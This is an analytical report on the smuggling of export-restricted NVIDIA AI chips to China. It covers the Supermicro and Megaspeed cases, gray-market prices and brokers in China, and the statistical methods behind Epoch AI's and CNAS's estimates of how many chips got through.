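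The indictment partly supports this account, since it describes defendants lying to a compliance team that had doubts. But Liaw was a founder and board member, which makes it harder to treat the scheme as something outsiders did to the company. Supermicro's August statement also denied knowledge only for its *current* senior leaders.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between its founding and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. NVIDIA had catalogued Megaspeed machines at various sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000, or 37% of the imports, were unaccounted for, and most of them seem to be Blackwell chips.

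EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a figure of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion for the hardware, close to Bloomberg's minimum. The $13.3 billion in the company's own records is almost three times as much, but it covers deals, which may not all lead to deliveries.

NVIDIA's account of the gap has changed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the change through reports by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. In mid-November 2025 NVIDIA told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. NVIDIA also told officials in Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them later said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and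 NVIDIA declined to comment.

NVIDIA also gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. The gap is the same size, which may be a coincidence. If it is not, NVIDIA could have looked for the 86,000 GPUs it knew about, found them all and truthfully reported that nothing was missing. That would resolve the contradiction in NVIDIA's statements but leave the other 50,000 unaccounted for. The untraced chips would then be the ones NVIDIA had sold through intermediaries and knew least about.

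A gap of this kind has several possible causes, and more than one may apply.

| Explanation | Innocent or guilty | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips were in storage until a data centre was ready | Innocent | NVIDIA said that additional warehouses held the missing hardware | NVIDIA gave no number |
| They arrived too late for the count | Innocent | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips in November 2025 alone | This covers about a third of the gap at most |
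| The two totals count different things | Innocent | One comes from imports and the other from converting servers and racks into GPUs | A counting error would have to be very large to explain 37% |
| Megaspeed sold or moved them lawfully within the region | Innocent | Cloud companies may resell equipment or shift it between sites | Megaspeed should have records that prove it |
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary received them without a licence | Guilty, though not smuggling into China | Megaspeed had large Chinese customers | The machines would still be in data centres outside China, where inspectors could find them |
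| Megaspeed or someone else sent them to China | Guilty | Megaspeed did not want NVIDIA to look into some of its chips | No public match between these imports and machines in China |

Storage is the most natural explanation and might be enough for an ordinary company, but the Supermicro case weakens it. If the allegations there are true, thousands of convincing boxes in a warehouse may prove nothing until an inspector opens them and tests the machines. The two operators' denials that they had any Megaspeed hardware also suggest that some of the 86,000 may not have been where NVIDIA recorded them. The real gap would then be larger than 50,000, though the operators might know the equipment under another tenant's name.

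NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that NVIDIA had learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He also said that smuggling does occur. A cloud company can have honest reasons to refuse an inspection, such as a promise of confidentiality to the customer using the machines, but Megaspeed was refusing the supplier on which its whole business depended.

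### The sales ban and the shipment that followed

NVIDIA says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 and has not lifted the ban. Malaysian trade records nevertheless show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The GB300 combines B300 GPUs with an NVIDIA-designed processor, and customers usually buy it in racks of 72. By the usual conversion, this delivery equals roughly 44,000 H100e, about 30 times the total for the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case.

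NVIDIA says that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but those can hardly account for 17,544 of NVIDIA's newest chips. The chips more likely came from another supplier. The $804 million order in Megaspeed's records was for GB300s and involved a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The two sums are close enough that they may describe the same hardware. If so, Megaspeed was able to keep buying after NVIDIA stopped selling to it, because a server maker that already had the chips, or could still order them, could supply them instead.

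An honest shipment to Malaysia did not yet need a licence, so this delivery is not in itself evidence of smuggling. By then, however, a supplier would have found it difficult to claim ignorance of the risk. Supermicro says it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, four months before NVIDIA did. NVIDIA told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. A year later Megaspeed was still an official NVIDIA cloud partner.

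### Three governments investigate

The US inquiry began before any of the press reports about the missing chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement of 16 November 2026, in which the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

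In February 2025, Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then been sent elsewhere. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence. They issued a warning, however, because they judged that the former executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down a role in the company. These findings concerned only the former executive and did not establish where the servers ended up.

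A simple count of chips would help most in Malaysia, where the trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to establish whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, had re-exported any of the chips it imported. The ministry added that it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

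Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", says it has cooperated with the American authorities, and has hired a US law firm to take a full inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could rule out several of the explanations in the table if it is thorough and outsiders can check it, but it would add little if it relies on Megaspeed's own lists.

### The December indictment connects the cases

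Prosecutors now say that some of the same people worked for the customers in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which had looked separate until December 2026. Epoch AI's April study judged that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably different firms, because Megaspeed's reported suppliers were NVIDIA itself and a server maker called Aivres. They may still be different firms.

On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Supermicro indictment, which adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. They accuse the three of diverting restricted technology to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*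 (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time that American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or accused NVIDIA of direct involvement.

Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say Shao used several companies to hide who the orders were for, and that one of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the indictment also describes Shao's electronics company as an affiliate of Megaspeed. Shao, like Chang, is a fugitive.

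*Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) gives more of the alleged sequence from the government's announcement. Around January 2025, Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's compliance process, so someone asked a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. The server maker placed a formal hold on Megaspeed in late February, but Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao. That April, a Southeast Asian company received instructions to order 1,000 servers for "Mr. Sam". The servers were for a Chinese conglomerate that prosecutors link to the military. If this is accurate, Supermicro's hold kept Megaspeed's name off the orders, but the orders continued.

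The new charges don't explain the missing 50,000 GPUs, which Megaspeed imported itself. The indictment alleges that other companies ordered servers to keep Megaspeed's name out of the paperwork, and those servers would probably not appear among its recorded imports. Prosecutors could therefore prove the charges even if all 50,000 GPUs were in Malaysian warehouses, and Liaw's acquittal would not show where the GPUs are.

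### How strong the evidence is

The Supermicro case provides much stronger evidence than the Megaspeed case that restricted servers reached China. It includes a participant's admission of guilt, camera footage, the defendants' messages and a specific quantity for a specific three-week period. The case is weaker on the total, which rests on the words "most of the servers", and on Liaw's role, which a jury has yet to consider.

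The Megaspeed gap is inferred from hardware being absent where someone expected it. Nobody has admitted wrongdoing, the two totals come from different sources, and NVIDIA has claimed to have found at least some of the machines. But there was resistance to inspection, and operators said they had no such hardware. In December, a grand jury also alleged that people had diverted other servers on Megaspeed's behalf. That allegation makes wrongdoing a more plausible explanation than it was when Epoch AI made its estimate, but it is unproven and includes no figure for how many of the 50,000 were diverted.

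Proof from China would be more useful than another count in Malaysia. *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs turned up in Shanghai as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, and that its maker, Gigabyte, traced it to a customer in Malaysia. No published evidence links that rack to Megaspeed. If investigators could match even a few machines in China to Megaspeed's import records in the same way, storage could not explain those machines, and the company would have to explain how they got there.

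## The market for restricted chips inside China

The company in Shanghai pledged the Gigabyte rack openly, and its serial number is in loan papers that went to Chinese regulators. China lets anyone who pays the taxes trade in these chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, so sellers can advertise, sign contracts and issue invoices. Outsiders can therefore watch much of the trade, but they mostly see offers, and some of the people making them have no chips to sell.

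### Sellers who advertise openly

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted NVIDIA chips online. A year later Quartz still gave that number as current and said many sellers offered delivery within weeks. In August 2024 the *New York Times* reported that 11 companies had told its journalists they sold or transported such chips.

Press reports that year also described single orders worth $103 million and $120 million. The larger order was for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or about $400,000 per eight-GPU machine. Both orders appear in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips.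 Among the listings that stated stock, those for servers offered about 1,200 GPUs on average and those for separate cards about 400. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024.

Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can list the same machines, and sellers may list goods they only hope to obtain. In mid-2025, some distributors were advertising the B300 before it had reached the market. The same doubts apply to any national total extrapolated from a sample of sellers.

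In July 2025 the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals that at least $1 billion worth of B200s and other restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper estimated that one seller, Gate of the Era, had sold several hundred servers with eight B200s each, for almost $400 million. If most of those sales fell within the same three months, one company handled over a third of the trade that the newspaper could document. The many adverts on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese social media apps, suggest a trade spread over many small dealers. Both may be true, since a few companies could own most of the stock while many others look for buyers for it.

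For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the American hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus recorded over 12 hours of interviews in Hong Kong, Taiwan and several mainland cities, and each person led the team to at least one other. The team travelled for three weeks and bought a smuggled GPU, according to the Online Journalism Awards' page on the investigation. It also found small-scale trade of a kind that rarely reaches court. In the western United States, one smuggler tested GPUs on a rig inside a Prius, and a buyer stripped graphics cards and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies. Because the team found its interviewees through introductions, the interviews can show how hardware moves but can't be used to estimate how much.

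### Brokers, owners and broken contracts

By the summer of 2026 the B300 was attracting people who knew little about computers. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300", 2026), from the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon operators trying to broker sales in Shenzhen. One broker, Zhou Zijie, closed no deals in two months. In August he heard that the owner of some B300 servers was staying at a hotel, and he found forty or fifty other brokers waiting there.

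Brokers are useful to owners, who cannot easily tell a real customer from a competitor or an informer and whose risk falls with each extra intermediary. Brokers ask buyers for a business licence and bank records, though some buyers send forgeries. Zhou's backer agreed to pay him about $5,000 in cryptocurrency for each server sold, well under 1% of the price.

Some of the stock is in Hong Kong. On 3 September another broker, Zhang Yilin, visited three warehouses there and saw at least four B300, eight H100 and more than ten H200 servers. His client had come to buy four servers with restricted chips from AMD, NVIDIA's American rival. Zhang's group first had to negotiate who would pay the mainland's value-added tax, and then its bank would not send dollars to the seller. A mainland trading company took over the sale and the customs papers, and took a share of the proceeds.

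Larger buyers order in advance. Li Ling, who works for a chip-services company that also procures servers, told Caijing that machines ordered from NVIDIA's first-tier agents must be switched on in a third country. They then travel through places such as Hong Kong and enter the mainland with their contents and origin declared. The minimum order through this channel is 128 servers, about as many as in the Taiwanese case. At September's price, that order would cost about 1.3 billion yuan, or $200 million.

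In early August Li quoted $1.35 million for a B300 server, with delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. A contract dated 8 September set the price at 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million), with delivery in batches over 4 to 8 weeks. Under the contract, the seller would owe 5% of its value for delivering late, or 30% plus a refund with interest for selling the servers to somebody else.

These penalties were too small to remove the incentive to default. Servers available immediately cost over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million by 10 October. A seller who broke the contract in October could pay the penalty of about 3.1 million, sell the same server at the new price and still be about 3.6 million yuan better off, before interest. Zhou, a frustrated broker who may be exaggerating, says that all the B300s on the spot market came from such defaults. Because sellers gain from defaulting when prices rise,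 buyers are most likely to lose a delivery when a replacement is most expensive.

Buyers also risk outright fraud. Zhang showed the magazine the records of a complaint to the Hong Kong police about an advance payment for memory chips worth over 8 million yuan. The intermediary had emptied the account and left for another country.

### Who buys

Purchases by public institutions are the best documented because the institutions announce them. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that uses public data to investigate illicit networks, reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for a 2024 *New York Times* inquiry. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted NVIDIA chips after the October 2022 export controls.

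In a report of September 2026, C4ADS (2026) describes three ways in which restricted chips probably still reach Chinese users:

- Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers had no recognised standing as NVIDIA dealers.
- Trade data show 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. The average of $268,000 would buy roughly one eight-GPU server.
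- Opaque ownership may conceal a Chinese interest in a foreign importer. The example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners, C4ADS believes, may have ties to China.

C4ADS says its numbers almost certainly understate the trade. The chips and shipments it traced are worth about $15 million, compared with the $1 billion that the *Financial Times* reported for three months. Its data are more useful as evidence of who buys the chips and how than of the trade's size.

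Some of that evidence is also weaker than it looks. C4ADS's July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples. A state telecommunications institute signed a contract for four A100s with a company that was not an authorised NVIDIA distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090s to operate a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The other two examples name no restricted GPU. One lists only controlled networking equipment, and the other only a "facial recognition server". Even a completed purchase does not show when the chip entered China, and both A100s and A800s were once legal to import.

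Costello (2026), writing for the business-data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in them. Many notices named NVIDIA products, and some appeared on the armed forces' official procurement channels. Military units tried to obtain NVIDIA hardware in about 500 instances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. But the records start in 2019, three years before the chip controls, and a request may never lead to a delivery. WireScreen also found more recent and more definite evidence in contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s that Tsinghua University awarded between November 2025 and May 2026.

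Private companies do not have to publish tenders, so these searches probably miss the largest buyers. Quartz reported in July 2025 that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. That figure measures demand, since the firms had not yet obtained the chips.

### What buyers pay

In mid-2025 a server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) in China, about 50% more than in the United States, and earned the seller a profit of over $100,000. Buyers had turned to B200s after the US banned H20 sales to China that April. The market calmed in July, when the US government promised to license H20 sales again. The H20 was far slower but legal, and some customers evidently saw less reason to buy a smuggled chip when they could get one. Others still wanted the B200 for its speed.

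Traders told the *Financial Times* that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Kuai Keji (快科技), in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), put the American price at about $400,000 that June, while Caijing gave $550,000 in October. The last column of the table shows the Chinese price as a multiple of each of these. The table's most recent prices come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) and Fang's (方) *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

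| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | In dollars | Source | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan | about $0.57 million | TechNews | 1.0–1.4 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | $0.8–1.0 million | Caijing | 1.5–2.5 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | Kuai Keji | 2.0–2.8 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | Caijing | 4.1–5.6 |
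| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | Caijing | 4.6–6.3 |
| Early November 2026 | not given | $2.8 million | Downing | 5.1–7.0 |
| Early December 2026 | not given | $3 million | Fang | 5.5–7.5 |

Most of these are asking prices, and from April many are for immediate delivery, so they are probably higher than what buyers pay on average. The price in the 8 September contract was about a third below the spot price quoted that month, but still roughly three to four times the American price.

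Kuai Keji attributes the rise up to June mainly to American action against shipments through third countries. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, also cites a customs freeze and reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Some buyers were adapting gaming cards instead. If an A100 server holds the usual eight chips, one priced at $82,000 cost about $33,000 per H100e, while a B300 server cost about $55,000 per H100e at the time. By December, the B300 price per H100e was $150,000.

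Limits on renting chips abroad came later. In early November NVIDIA was requiring overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, and the American rule on remote access followed within two weeks. Customers who could not buy servers turned to rentals inside China, where the price of renting B300s rose by almost 10% from mid-November. In the United States the rental price fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, so a worldwide shortage was not the cause. As recently as September 2024 the *Financial Times* had reported that NVIDIA's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in America. The new limits can explain only the last part of the rise in server prices, because a B300 server already cost $2.5 million in early October.

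A higher price could mean that fewer chips are arriving or that more buyers are competing for them, and nobody has published sales volumes that would show which. Either way, buyers who can pay the price can no longer be sure of getting the chips. Shenzhen resellers said in early December that the B300 had sold out and that anyone who needed a machine at once would have to take an H200, an H100 or even an A100.

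### Repairs without NVIDIA

Chips that run around the clock for years break down, and NVIDIA refuses to service those that reached China unlawfully. About a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repair them instead, according to a July 2025 Reuters investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*. Two of the firms said they worked mainly on A100s and H100s. One entered the business in late 2024 and was already repairing up to 500 GPUs a month.

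TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* reports, from the same investigation, that one firm's owners founded a second company just for AI chips, with a test room that can simulate a data centre of up to 256 servers. Another firm repaired about 200 chips a month and typically charged 10% of the original purchase price. The work includes replacing fans, mending circuit boards, diagnosing memory faults and testing software. Gamers Nexus met repairers who salvage spare parts from dead boards and rebuild GPUs with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions have.

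NVIDIA says only it and its authorised partners can provide full support. It calls running restricted products without firmware and software updates "a non-starter", according to Notebookcheck (2025). The repair trade is good evidence against this for A100s and H100s, since owners would hardly pay a tenth of the purchase price to fix chips they could not use. The evidence is weaker for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which is a newer and more complicated machine. When a GPU is beyond repair, its owner has no warranty and must buy a replacement on the gray market at the going price.

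### Where restricted chips have turned up

In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Local resellers had supplied the servers after the rules tightened in November 2023, but Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought their stock before then. The same question does not arise for Blackwell chips, because exporting them to China has always required a licence. Two discoveries in the autumn of 2026 involved Blackwell chips.

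The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s, enough for four ordinary servers, through monitoring systems linked to the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Liu first reported the finding that October in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not determine where the chips were, so they may be in a data centre outside China. If they belong to China Telecom, the company would have needed an American licence even outside China. NVIDIA responded that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", which is a fair description of 32 chips but less fair for the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

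The rack in Shanghai is stronger evidence because its serial number identifies a particular machine. Bloomberg found the number in loan filings, as The Business Times (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, a GB300 system with 72 GPUs, to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. A GB300 rack is 2 metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and NVIDIA's chief executive once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

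At November's price for B300 servers, 72 GPUs would have been worth about $25 million. If the rack was the loan's only security, the bank lent slightly more than half that amount. Buyers can thus borrow against gray-market hardware to cover part of its price, which makes high prices easier to afford.

Gigabyte replied on 30 November that it had matched the serial number to a server it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but did not know how the machine got to China, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte requires its customers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers. It did not name the Malaysian customer, but believed it had later sent that customer smaller shipments. It said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach.

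The data centre has ties to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Shuoyao describes its relations with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, although shipping records list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. These links do not show that Megaspeed ever owned the rack.

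The rack may be part of a larger stock. Days before Bloomberg's report, Reuters found central-bank records in which firms with ties to Alice Huang pledged AI hardware worth up to $270 million as collateral for funding. Much of it was registered at the same site. Some of the hardware may be legal in China, and investigators would need more serial numbers to find out.

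## Estimating how many chips got through

Gigabyte could trace the rack in Shanghai because a loan document listed its serial number. Nobody can trace smuggled chips as a whole this way, because there is no complete record of where NVIDIA's chips are meant to be or where they are. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) identified this gap as a primary problem for enforcement.

The people best placed to count the chips have little reason or no opportunity to do so. CNAS pointed out in 2025 that an American exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company gains little by learning more about its chips than the rules demand. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. Outside researchers showed how Western chips reached Russia's armed forces, but only because Ukrainian soldiers had recovered the weapons, and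 nobody recovers servers from Chinese data centres.

Estimates therefore start from the parts of the trade that have come to light. One method adds up known diversions and scales up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each sells. In principle, both methods measure the same quantity, because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI used both in its April 2026 study, which covers chips physically moved into China up to the end of 2025.

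### Scaling up the known cases

The twelve alleged cases on Epoch AI's list involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student and six chips. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai order. Over half of the 30,000 H100e outside the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases comes from the Singapore investigation, where Epoch AI counts about 10,000 H100s for Aperia and 5,600 for Li Ming. Nobody has established that the servers in that investigation reached China.

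Some of these counts are converted from dollar values. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, at an average of $31,000 each. That is roughly the price of the GPUs alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data puts the average 2025 price at about $26,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200. But the $2.5 billion in the indictment is the value of complete servers, which cost more. H100 servers have generally sold for about $35,000 per GPU, and B200 servers outside China cost roughly $38,000 per GPU in mid-2025. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 68,000 chips, or 120,000 H100e instead of 141,000, a small difference compared with the adjustments that follow.

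Some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of what the reports and indictments describe is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. (A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.)

The larger adjustment is for schemes that have escaped notice. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reporters or authorities have uncovered 25% of all smuggled chips. Nobody can measure this detection rate directly, so Epoch AI looked at the rates for other offences, including tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling. Police usually have to catch a drug shipment in transit, whereas catching a repeat chip smuggler can also expose earlier sales.

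With these two values, anyone can reproduce the basic calculation:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

At a detection rate of 10%, the total rises to almost 2.3 million. At 80%, the two adjustments cancel out and the total returns to 282,000.

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The note is probably closer to what the model uses, because its median of 24.5% is the geometric mean of its two limits (√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245). That is where the median lies in a lognormal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values), which Epoch AI also uses for the number of sellers. Limits of 10% and 80% would give a median of 28%. The discrepancy has a limited effect on the total because it involves only the high rates, where the total changes slowly as the rate varies.

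Epoch AI does not start from the full 282,000 H100e. Its range for Supermicro begins at half the alleged $2.5 billion, and its range for Megaspeed runs from none of the 50,000 missing GPUs to all of them. The table shows how the total changes with these choices and the detection rate. Every total includes the 20% discount for inaccurate reports, and the last row counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025.

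| What counts as diverted to China | H100e in known cases | Total at 10% detection | At 25% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything alleged | 282,000 | 2.26 million | 900,000 | 376,000 | 282,000 |
| Midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed | 191,000 | 1.53 million | 610,000 | 255,000 | 191,000 |
| Midpoint for Supermicro, nothing for Megaspeed | 136,000 | 1.09 million | 434,000 | 181,000 | 136,000 |
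| $510 million for Supermicro, nothing for Megaspeed | 59,000 | 470,000 | 188,000 | 78,000 | 59,000 |

Epoch AI's own median for this method is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The midpoints for the two large cases account for most of the drop from 900,000. Epoch AI also allows for doubt about whether the chips in each smaller case arrived, which would lower the figure further. For the estimate to come out at 530,000, the known cases must be reduced to about 166,000 H100e, or 59% of the list, before the general discount.

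Epoch AI's model is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI takes the median and the interval from the resulting distribution of totals.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

CNAS developed the second method for its estimate of smuggling in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* had counted roughly 70 distributors. CNAS assumed the true number could be half or double that and used a 90% interval of 38 to 150. It also assumed each distributor moved an average of between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

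Epoch AI used both ranges for 2024. If both are lognormal, their midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which multiply to 118,000 chips. Some users arrange the import themselves, without a seller. Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle 82% of the trade, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Dividing by 82% raises the estimate to 144,000 chips.

The full model gives each seller its own volume, so a few very large sellers can pull up the total. It also includes a random factor that raises or lowers all sellers' volumes together, as a change in demand would. Without this factor, high and low draws would largely cancel out across 75 sellers, and the result would look far too precise.

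For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimated range to 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reporters had counted them and it did not know whether the market had grown or shrunk. For the three months when Washington blocked H20 sales, it also raised its upper limit on a seller's volume to 40,000 chips a year, because Gate of the Era's sales had shown that the old limit was too low. Those sales, worth almost $400 million, would have been about 7,000 B200s at the prices of the time. If the company sold them all within those three months, its annual rate was about 28,000.

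This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper bound is so high because the method multiplies two very uncertain numbers.

The volume per seller is the less certain of the two. CNAS's lower limit is close to the average it had calculated from press reports, about 200 chips per seller a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would have moved only 15,000 chips in 2024. CNAS extended its range far above that average because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, though it admitted that the press is more likely to notice large orders.

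Later evidence supports the higher volumes. Allen recounts in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each provided evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per H100, the price in one large order that year, $100 million would buy 2,000 chips. The eight networks together would have moved at least 16,000, more than the low calculation allows for the whole market. Epoch AI's list of cases includes only three brokers with deals of that size, so it may be missing some allegations that were already public.

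A more serious problem is that the same chip can pass through several sellers. In the Shenzhen trade that Caijing described, an importer may sell to a dealer, who sells to another dealer before the chip reaches a user. If the volumes that sellers reported to journalists include sales to one another, multiplying the number of sellers by their average volume counts those chips more than once. If each chip were sold twice on average, correcting for this would halve the resale estimate. Neither CNAS nor Epoch AI explicitly corrects for it.

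### How two estimates become one

Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion method because indictments often include specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that the median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and comparable to what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

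The combined median of 660,000 H100e is higher than the two separate medians would suggest, because both distributions have long tails of high values. The midpoint of the separate medians, 530,000 and 700,000, is 615,000, and giving more weight to the diversion estimate should lower the figure further. But when one draw is 400,000 and the other 2 million, their average is well above both medians, and this happens often enough to raise the median of the averages. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect. Perhaps 50,000 of the 660,000 H100e therefore come from the method of combining the estimates rather than from evidence about smuggling.

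Averaging the two methods also narrows the interval, because an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This would be justified if the methods made independent errors, but if one of them is simply wrong, averaging hides the problem. An analyst who thought either method might be right, without knowing which, would get a median between 530,000 and 700,000 and an interval of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

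### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

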